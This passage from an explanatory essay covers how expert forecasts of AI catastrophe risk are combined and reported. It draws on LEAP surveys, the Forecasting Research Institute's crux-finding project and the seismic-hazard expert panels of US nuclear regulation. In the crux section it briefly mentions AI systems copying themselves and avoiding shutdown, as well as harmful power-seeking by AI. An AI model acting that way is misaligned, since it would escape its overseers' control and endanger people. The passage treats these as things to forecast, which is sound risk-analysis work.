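Another limitation is that two people who both assume rapid progress can imagine different machines. One may picture brilliant software and clumsy robots, and the other robots that can work in any factory. Their disagreement about the economy would then partly be about AI. Karger and colleagues think this had little effect, because respondents whose written explanations departed from the scenarios mostly did so in the same direction, towards better software and worse robots.

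### LEAP's forecasts under slow and rapid progress

For catastrophe, the Forecasting Research Institute used similar scenarios in LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The median expert gave these probabilities that AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years:

| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
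| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The scenario thus matters far more here than for GDP growth, but it can't explain differences of a hundredfold or more between experts. If two people accepted the median answers in the table, but one was certain of slow progress and the other of rapid progress, their estimates for 2100 would differ only fivefold. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for human extinction within a decade is at least twice the median LEAP expert's answer for 2050, even under rapid progress. Most of that gap must come from what the two expect advanced AI to do, as did most of the gap between the groups in the 2022 tournament.

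As with AIRO's conditional forecasts, the ratios do not measure how much risk faster progress would cause, because rapid progress can be a sign of other dangers. Suppose there is a 50% chance of fierce competition between AI companies, which would make rapid progress 60% likely instead of 20% and raise the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 8% because companies would skip safety tests. Suppose also that the speed of progress itself has no effect on the risk. Rapid progress would still be a sign of competition, so a careful expert would give a risk of 6.5% under rapid progress and 4% otherwise. A law that slowed AI down but left the competition as it was would leave the risk at 5%.

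The institute says the scenarios only partially identify the extra risk from rapid progress. Karger and colleagues give a similar caution about their estimate of the jobs AI would displace. An analyst could get closer to a causal answer by asking the experts about a specific intervention, such as a treaty that delays the rapid scenario by five years, and telling them what else to hold fixed.

In the same wave, experts disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe. The institute divided each expert's estimate of the risk from AI by their estimate of the risk from all causes this century. The median share was about two thirds under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress. Some experts with high shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others treated the non-AI routes as separate dangers. Two people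 could therefore expect the same pandemic and disagree only about whether to attribute it to AI. An analyst should settle this in the wording of the question before looking for deeper causes of disagreement.

### Looking for questions that would change minds

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view of the larger issue. Suppose two people agree that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a safeguard fails its next test and 1% if it passes. One thinks the safeguard is 95% likely to fail and the other thinks it is 5% likely, so their overall estimates are about 19% and 2%, but they will agree on the risk once they know the test result.

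Most questions are less helpful. Suppose instead that both people put the chance of failure at 50%. One would move from 20% to 30% after a failure or 10% after a pass, and the other would move from 0.55% to 1% or 0.1%. The gap would grow to 29 points after a failure or shrink to 9.9 after a pass, which averages 19.45 points, the same as before the test. When two people assign the same probabilities to a test's results, the test can't narrow the gap on average, however much it would move each of them.

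In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to look for cruxes in their disagreement about AI risk, and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The 11 concerned participants were subject experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls.

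At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their forecasts.

Both groups proposed questions that would have answers by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments for the danger but said that a real demonstration would make them more worried. The concerned participants would be less worried if years of progress passed without one. But the institute expected the answer to one of the top questions to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

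Changes in the sceptics' estimates are hard to see in percentage points, though. If the median sceptic's estimate rose tenfold, from 0.12% to 1.2%, the gap would close by only about one point, but the ratio of the concerned group's estimate to the sceptics' would fall from 167 to 17. An analyst should measure a crux in both percentage points and ratios, since a tenfold change in a sceptic's estimate could matter a great deal to someone deciding on a precaution.

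A large disagreement can persist even when one question could greatly reduce it, although the institute suggests that the people involved would already disagree less. In the first test example, the two people know exactly what would settle their dispute and have to wait for the result. But the project didn't find such a question about AI. The two groups' most informative questions were mostly different. The concerned group's were about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and harmful power-seeking by AI. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI's abilities were weak cruxes for both.

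### Why so little moved

One explanation is that the participants didn't engage properly or misunderstood each other. The institute found moderate evidence against this. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. However, a reader pointed out that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left out its first point, that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. A discussion of individual probabilities can miss this kind of structural disagreement.

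The institute found better support for the explanation that the groups had different long-term expectations. Both groups thought it likely that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

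For the next thousand years, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. This question also covered severe falls in population or well-being, which the earlier one did not. The broader definition and the longer period may both have narrowed the gap, but these two figures don't show how much each contributed.

A third explanation is that the groups reason about the future differently. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from cases where a more intelligent species drove others extinct, and they put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader replied that this reliance on theory may not be a general preference, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while someone who expects continuity can point to the record.

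Another reader argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that when such an argument fails to persuade people with good forecasting records, that is strong evidence against it. This reader also thought that people worried about catastrophe had more reason to be biased than the sceptics, because their work would be among the most important in history if they were right. These are fair reasons for caution, but a good record on short-range questions is limited evidence about catastrophe risk, and the sceptics may also be too attached to the method that gave them their good records.

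Social influence could also have kept both groups from changing their views. For both, a highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI. The institute also recruited people because they disagreed strongly, which probably made them less likely to shift. A sample of 22 participants is too small to show how typical their stubbornness is.

Larger panels have since moved somewhat closer on AI's importance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how 264 LEAP experts and superforecasters twice rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap. A high rating can mean enormous benefits as well as harm, so two people who agree on it may still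 disagree about the risk.

### What an answer is worth

A question can be interesting, and even change experts' minds, without being worth paying to answer. The value of information is the amount by which learning something improves the expected result of a decision:

value of information = expected result of deciding after learning the answer − expected result of deciding now

In the four-expert example, suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units and a precaution costing 5 units would prevent it. If we treat the four answers to each premise as equally likely to be right, and the premises as independent, the risk is 7.4%. Doing nothing then has an expected cost of 7.4 units, so someone who has to decide now should pay for the precaution.

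Now suppose that research could first reveal which answer about the damage is right. If it is 70% or 30%, the risk is 18.4% or 7.9%, and the precaution is still worth buying. If it is 10% or 2%, the risk is 2.6% or 0.5%, and it is cheaper to go without. The expected cost is (5 + 5 + 2.6 + 0.5) / 4 = 3.3, so the research is worth up to 5 − 3.3 = 1.7 units. The same calculation for each premise gives:

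| Research settles | Expected cost with the answer | Value of the research |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the hazard arises | 5.0 | 0 |
| Whether safeguards fail | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Whether the damage is catastrophic | 3.3 | 1.7 |

"Settles" here means finding the right probability for the premise, not finding out what will happen. Research on the hazard is worth nothing because the risk stays above 5% whichever expert is right about the hazard. If the precaution cost 20 units instead of 5, research on any single premise would be worth nothing, because none of the twelve possible answers would raise the risk enough to justify buying the precaution.

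The result changes if the experts represent rival theories and one of them is right about everything. Settling any one premise then shows which expert to believe about the other two. If the precaution costs 5 units, research on any of the three premises, including the hazard, is worth 2.1 units. So a premise that contributes little to the gap can still be the best one to study if it is much cheaper to investigate and settling it would show which expert's model to trust.

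## Reporting the result and using it in a decision

Engineers who design a nuclear power plant have to decide how strong an earthquake it must withstand. Large earthquakes are so rare east of the Rocky Mountains that engineers can't decide this from the historical record alone, so they rely on experts' judgements. Analysts combine these judgements into a hazard curve, which gives the yearly probability that shaking at a site exceeds each level. US siting rules require applicants to address the uncertainty in such estimates, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists this kind of probabilistic analysis as a suitable method. In the 1980s, two large studies of mostly the same plants gave conflicting results, and regulators had to make decisions despite the conflict.

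### Two studies of the same plants

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did one of the studies for the NRC, covering all 69 nuclear plant sites in the eastern United States. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, sponsored the other study, which covered most of the same sites. Both appeared in final form in 1989. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, report that the two studies' mean hazards differed significantly at most sites, while their medians differed much less.

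The studies differed in how they handled ground motion, which is how strongly a given earthquake shakes a site some distance away. Livermore asked each member of a panel to weight a set of models and kept discussion among the members to a minimum. EPRI relied on a few analysts at one consulting company, who held workshops to gather information and then chose three models and their weights.

By 1987 Livermore had recognised that the model used by one member of its panel, known as ground-motion expert 5, could dominate the upper end of its results, especially for sites on rock. The dispute over the model was serious enough that the US Department of Energy, in a 1992 standard, plotted Livermore's mean hazard for the Savannah River Site both with and without expert 5.

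In an invented example, four experts put the yearly chance of dangerous shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The mean is about 1 in 4,800, or 21 times the median. Budnitz and colleagues warn that under equal weights, one indefensibly high answer can outweigh all the others, and the result may be a figure that nobody on the panel considers representative, including the expert who gave the high answer.

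Livermore later consulted its experts again. According to DOE, the revised means were significantly lower than the earlier ones and used a narrower range of uncertainty about ground motion. But expert 5's input doesn't account for the whole conflict with EPRI. Budnitz and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences in both inputs and procedures, and say that several years of comparisons produced no completely satisfactory explanation.

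### How expert panels changed

In early 1993 the NRC, DOE and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), whose seven members wrote the 1997 *Recommendations*. They decided not to work out which study was correct. Their main conclusion was that hazard estimates usually differ because of procedure rather than earth science, so most of their advice is about how to run a panel.

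They found that earlier panels had given the experts too little time to argue face to face. Sponsors had often fixed the weights before anyone had answered, and no single person was responsible for the combined result. Experts were also unsure whether to defend their own theory or to judge everyone's. For the most difficult questions, the committee recommended a procedure that works roughly as follows:

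1. A small team, usually two or three people, takes responsibility for the combined estimate. It includes someone who knows the subject and someone who knows how to elicit probabilities.
2. The experts study a common set of data and hear the supporters of each model defend it.
3. Each expert gives an estimate as a judge of all the models, not as an advocate for one.
4. The experts see one another's estimates, discuss the reasons for the differences and revise their answers.
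5. Each expert then estimates how opinion is distributed in the whole informed scientific community.
6. The team combines the answers and takes the result back to the experts. Independent reviewers follow the process from the start.

In the fifth step, the experts need to agree only on a distribution that fairly represents what informed scientists think about the hazard. In the committee's workshops, this was much easier than agreeing on the hazard itself. Experts who disagreed about which single ground-motion model they would choose gave remarkably similar weights to the whole range of models.

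It also offers a way to handle outliers. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998), in *Use of Technical Expert Panels*, describe an expert who was certain that the whole northeastern United States would have earthquakes of the highest intensity on the standard scale. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give this view a fifth of the total weight. If the panel agrees that only one in a hundred specialists would hold it, the team can give it a hundredth instead.

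In the four-expert example, the same adjustment would lower the arithmetic mean from 15.4% to about 4.2% if Expert 1 represented one specialist in a hundred and the other three shared the remaining weight equally. But Budnitz and colleagues define an outlier as an expert whose view is far from the others' and who cannot support it with data or reasoning that the others find solid. Expert 1 may have good reasons. The people who disagree with the outlier also judge whether the support is solid, which is a risk if most of a field shares the same mistake, because the method aims to describe scientific opinion accurately even when that opinion is wrong.

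The former rivals eventually developed a common model of earthquake sources. *Central and Eastern United States seismic source characterization for nuclear facilities* reports that the work ran from April 2008 to December 2011 and used the third of SSHAC's four levels of study. PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants* reports that EPRI, DOE and the NRC released the model jointly, that it replaced the source models in use since the late 1980s, and that the NRC asked plants to reassess their hazards with it. This is good evidence that the procedure can produce a result that opposing organisations accept, but little evidence that the result is accurate, because the earthquakes that would test it may not come for centuries.

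### The mean or a percentile

Even a better panel produces a range of hazard estimates, but the regulator needs one figure to compare with a safety limit. Analysts usually generate the range with a logic tree. Each uncertain choice, such as which ground-motion model to use, splits the tree into weighted branches, and each path through the tree gives one hazard estimate. The regulator can use the weighted mean of these estimates or a percentile, such as the median or the 85th.

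Choosing between the mean and the median can change a design. In a study for the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, Savy of Livermore recommended the median. The median yearly probability was 4 in 10,000 for shaking of 0.13 g, or 13% of the acceleration due to gravity, and 2 in 10,000 for shaking of 0.19 g. If the mean probability had been twice the median at every level of shaking, an engineer with a target of 4 in 10,000 who used the mean would have had to design for 0.19 g instead of 0.13 g.

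In 2005, the choice between reporting the mean hazard and reporting percentiles became an open dispute. As Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva recount in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, Robin McGuire, Allin Cornell and Gabriel Toro held that the mean hazard is the hazard, and Roger Musson agreed that using percentiles abandons probability. Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer described the hazard with percentiles. The manual page *logic trees*, from the hazard software project OpenQuake, says the interpretation of the branches and their weights has been intensely debated ever since.

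The best argument for the mean is that it is the probability the regulator needs. If the limit is a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, and exactly one of the rival models is the right one to use, the law of total probability gives the chance as the weighted mean of the models' probabilities. Unlike percentiles, means can also be added across sites, so the sum over all 69 sites is the expected number of sites with excessive shaking in a year.

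Percentiles also depend on how analysts classify uncertainty. Seismologists separate randomness in earthquakes from lack of knowledge about them, and the percentiles show only the lack of knowledge. Suppose one analyst assumes that earthquakes strike at random across a region, and another assumes that they come from faults whose number and positions are unknown. Both may arrive at nearly the same mean hazard, but the second will report a much wider range. An owner who had to meet a limit at the 85th percentile could pass by using the first analyst's cruder model.

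On the other side, Marzocchi and colleagues point out that a site has one long-run frequency of strong shaking, and the mean will almost never equal it. In their example, Tim has two coins, which land heads 30% and 40% of the time, and Tom has three, two of which land heads 70% of the time and one 80%. If we pick a boy at random and then one of his coins at random before every toss, heads will come up 54% of the time. But if we pick a coin only once and keep tossing it, the long-run frequency will be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%. They think a hazard study is like the second case, because the right model, though unknown, stays the same from year to year. A test that compares observed earthquakes only with the mean could therefore reject a sound study.

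Percentiles also have a practical justification. As the Livermore case illustrates, a regulator may reasonably refuse to base a design on one extreme branch that nobody can defend.

The coin example is a strong argument for publishing the whole distribution, but it gives little reason to avoid using the mean in a decision. Someone who has to bet on the next toss, without knowing which coin it is, should still treat heads as 54% likely. The mean is not enough to predict repeated tosses of the same coin. The chance of ten heads in a row is 2.7%, but multiplying 54% by itself ten times gives only about 0.2%. Marzocchi and colleagues say that the mean is as legitimate as the median or any other single summary.

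In *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment* (2012), Musson again defended treating the weights as probabilities, arguing that one common objection works only if each branch represents its model as "true". A weight can instead express the chance that a model is the one an engineer should use. In *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Seismic Hazard Analysis* (2017), Marzocchi and Jordan argue that neither a purely subjective nor a purely frequency-based reading of the mean hazard is adequate. They propose defining a series of comparable observations, such as whether shaking at a site exceeds some level in each of many periods, so that statisticians can test models built by experts. Nobody can observe a series of human extinctions, so this argument for percentiles is much weaker for the risks the four experts are judging.

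In the four-expert example, the 64 combinations of the experts' answers have a mean of 7.4% and an 85th percentile of about 16%. A regulator who sets a limit of 5% and applies it to the 85th percentile is cautious twice, in the limit and in the percentile. Others can see and debate the caution more easily if all of it is in the limit.

Even the word "mean" can be ambiguous. Suppose two equally weighted models give 0.1 g and 0.4 g as the ground motion with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, and in both models ground motion twice as strong is four times as rare. Averaging the ground motions gives 0.25 g. Averaging the probabilities at each level of ground motion gives a curve that reaches 1 in 10,000 at 0.29 g. *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (2008) suggests that averaging the ground motions may make more sense.

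### When the spread matters

For a single bet, only the mean probability matters, because the expected loss is that probability multiplied by the loss the catastrophe would cause. A precaution that removes the whole risk is therefore worth the same whether all the models give 10% or half give 1% and half give 19%.

Alex Bates, who recombined survey answers about AI risk, replies that low-risk and high-risk worlds call for different plans, and the average risk doesn't help anyone design one. Bates therefore wants funders to spend much more on finding out which kind of world this is. The urns that one of Bates's readers described can show when this is right. In each case the chance of drawing a dangerous ball is 10%, and the ball would cause a loss of 100 units. The middle three columns give the average number of units that an action saves, before subtracting any cost of the action itself:

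| How the 10% arises | Halve the risk in any urn | Find out which urn it is | Swap it for the safest urn | Chance of disaster in ten draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One urn with a 10% risk | 5 | 0 | 0 | 65% |
| Equal chances of a 1% urn and a 19% urn | 5 | 2 | 9 | 49% |
| A 90% chance of a 0.1% urn and a 10% chance of a 99.1% urn | 5 | 4.4 | 9.9 | 11% |

Halving the risk in whichever urn is on the table saves the same amount in every row, so someone whose only option is to halve the risk doesn't need to know the spread.

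Identifying the urn is valuable only if the answer can change what someone does. The column assumes that 5 units buys a precaution that removes all the risk, and compares buying it in every case with buying it only for a dangerous urn. In the last row, someone who knows which urn it is can safely keep the 5 units nine times out of ten.

Swapping the urn changes which world the person is in. The spread matters most for this option because if there is only one kind of urn, there is nothing to swap it for. In the last row, a swap cuts the risk from 10% to 0.1%, even if the person never learns which urn was there before. For AI, the equivalent would be research that turned a world where people couldn't contain a power-seeking system into one where they could.

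The last column assumes that the person draws ten times from the same urn and puts the ball back each time. The chance of at least one disaster falls from 65% to 11% as the spread grows, because the bad draws are concentrated in one urn.

The mean is enough to compare two actions if it is the mean risk that would remain after each action, over the whole period. The analyst can't calculate this from today's mean alone, because some actions work only in the high-risk cases.

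### Six estimates and one threshold

A complete precaution that costs 5 units, against a catastrophe that would cost 100, is worth buying if the risk is above 5%. The twelve answers in the four-expert example lead to different decisions depending on how the analyst combines them:

| Estimate | Choice behind it | Buy the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| 15.4% | Multiply each expert's answers, then take the arithmetic mean of the totals | Yes |
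| 7.4% | Mix the experts' answers in all 64 ways, then take the arithmetic mean | Yes |
| 5.5% | Multiply each expert's answers, then take the median of the totals | Yes |
| 4.1% | Take the geometric mean of odds for each premise, then multiply | No |
| 2.9% | Multiply each expert's answers, then take the geometric mean of odds of the totals | No |
| 2.8% | Mix the experts' answers in all 64 ways, then take the median | No |

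Using the arithmetic mean favors the precaution, whether or not the analyst keeps each expert's answers together. Using the geometric mean of odds leads to a decision against it, whether the analyst pools before or after multiplying. With the median, the decision depends on whether the analyst mixes answers from different experts.

Other choices can also reverse the decision. The next table changes one thing at a time, starting from the experts' own totals:

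| Rule | Change | Estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Leave out Expert 1 | 15.4% to 3.7% | Reversed |
| Arithmetic mean | Leave out Expert 4 | 15.4% to 20.5% | Same |
| Median | Find the midpoint in log-odds | 5.5% to 3.7% | Reversed |
| Geometric mean of odds | Leave out Expert 4 | 2.9% to 10.3% | Reversed |
| Geometric mean of odds | Count Expert 1 double | 2.9% to 5.7% | Reversed |
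| Geometric mean of odds | Add an independent route with a 10% risk | 2.9% to 12.6% | Reversed |

The median's "yes" is the most fragile, because a different convention for taking the median of an even number of experts could reverse it. The last row matters most in practice. A forgotten route to catastrophe that is 10% likely would justify the precaution under any pooling rule, so the analyst's time may be better spent looking for missing routes than refining the formula.

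The method matters only if the precaution costs between 2.8 and 15.4 units. Outside that range, all six estimates lead to the same decision.

If the price falls in that range and the analyst can't decide between methods, comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes can help. If the right figure is 2.9%, buying the precaution for 5 units wastes 2.1 units on average. If it is 15.4%, going without the precaution costs an average of 10.4 units more than buying it. The precaution is then worth buying for anyone who thinks there is at least a 17% chance that the higher figure is right. But this calculation takes an arithmetic mean over the two methods, so a firm believer in the geometric mean of odds might not accept it.

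### What to disclose

Readers can check a combined estimate, or adapt it to their own decision, only if they know how the analyst got it. Hazard studies for nuclear plants already have a standard for this in the *Recommendations*, whose documentation chapter covers the inputs, the weight of each curve, sensitivity analyses, comparisons with other studies and machine-readable data files. Douglas, Ulrich and colleagues note in *Comparison of the Ranges of Uncertainty Captured in Different Seismic-Hazard Studies* that many studies publish the expected ground motion for the mean, the median and several percentiles, which lets others compare how much uncertainty each study captured.

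For an estimate of catastrophe risk, a report should disclose:

- the exact event and deadline, the wording of every question, the format of the answers and the date on which the experts gave them
- how many people the analyst invited, how many answered or dropped out, who chose them and who paid
- every expert's answer to every premise and to the question about the whole risk, without names if necessary
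- every answer that the analyst changed or removed, including replacements for 0% and 100%
- whether the experts had already allowed for other people's views and for errors in their own models
- the pooling rule and the weights, and whether the analyst chose them before seeing the answers
- whether the analyst kept each expert's answers together, and any correlation that the calculation assumes
- the routes to catastrophe and the rival models that the estimate leaves out
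- the result under each rule that could reasonably apply, and with each expert or group left out
- the decision that the estimate is for, and the threshold at which it would change

Publishing individual answers can conflict with confidentiality, because colleagues may recognise an expert on a panel of four. The analyst can at least publish the experts' overall probabilities in order of size. Readers can then recalculate the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds, but they cannot repeat any analysis of the premises.

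A short summary is enough. For the four-expert example, it could give the range of the experts' totals (0.05% to 50.4%), the arithmetic mean (15.4%) and the geometric mean of odds (2.9%). The arithmetic mean applies if the experts have rival models, and the geometric mean of odds applies if they judge shared evidence differently; the summary could include this too. It should also include the arithmetic mean without Expert 1, which is 3.7%. A journalist who quoted only one of these numbers would still mislead readers, but anyone who checked the source would see the others.

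A reported probability needs a date because panels' estimates change. The estimate from AIRO, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI models, started at 6% for an AI catastrophe by 2050. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, puts it at less than 5%. AIRO's estimate can change weekly, so both figures may well have been right at the time.

### Criticism of publishing such numbers

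Harford, an economist and journalist, wrote that article after Evan Hubinger's post about human extinction. It starts from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that many expert forecasters are vague and that few people hold them to account. Tetlock's remedy is to define the event precisely, set a deadline and wait. Harford observes that waiting is of little use when the event is human extinction.

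Harford also questions what the forecasts are for. People make predictions as small talk, to attract attention or to build a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, did well by heavily advertising the predictions that had come true. A probability of doom can do all of this without helping anyone make a decision, and Harford worries that it draws attention away from nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers.

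Even an accurate forecast may not be enough to guide a decision. Harford retells a story from the strategist Kees van der Heijden about planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their forecast might have been perfectly accurate, but they hadn't seriously considered whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government can't tell from a 10% estimate of catastrophe risk whether to prepare for misuse, loss of control or something else.

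Shendruk goes further and argues that a better method wouldn't help, because there are no data to put into it. On this view, readers who accept an expert's figure are trusting the expert's reputation. Shendruk quotes a warning from a survey of thousands of AI researchers that experts in a subject have often forecast poorly. Shendruk also suspects that talk of extinction benefits people in the industry, partly by distracting from harms that AI already causes. The AI Incident Database has collected more than 1,600 reports of such harms and near misses.

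The earthquake studies partly answer Shendruk. Seismologists also have few or no examples of the events that matter most in the eastern United States, and Budnitz and colleagues acknowledge that scientists don't yet understand well what causes earthquakes there. Engineers must still decide how strong to make walls. But seismologists can learn from physics and thousands of smaller earthquakes, and forecasters of AI catastrophe have much less. Even with these advantages, individual experts differed widely, as the NRC acknowledges in its later guidelines for such studies. These differences are a reason to publish ranges and methods, and to be suspicious of a single figure on social media.

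An estimate still involves guesswork when it is reported without numbers. A "meaningful risk" can mean 1% or 50%, so two people who accept the phrase may still disagree completely about what to do. Numbers reveal such disagreements and let others check for contradictions. They can also give less cause for alarm. The LEAP experts' median of 2% by 2050 is far below the figures that make headlines, and without that survey readers would have only the headlines for comparison.

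Harford accepts part of this case. He thinks one advantage of AIRO is that it also forecasts smaller disasters, such as a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of losses, which people can observe and which may provide some evidence about larger ones. Asking about each premise separately also partly answers the objection about the mainframe planners, because it makes experts describe how a catastrophe would happen. The criticism is strongest against a bare p(doom), which nobody can check or use to choose a precaution because it has no event, deadline or decision attached.
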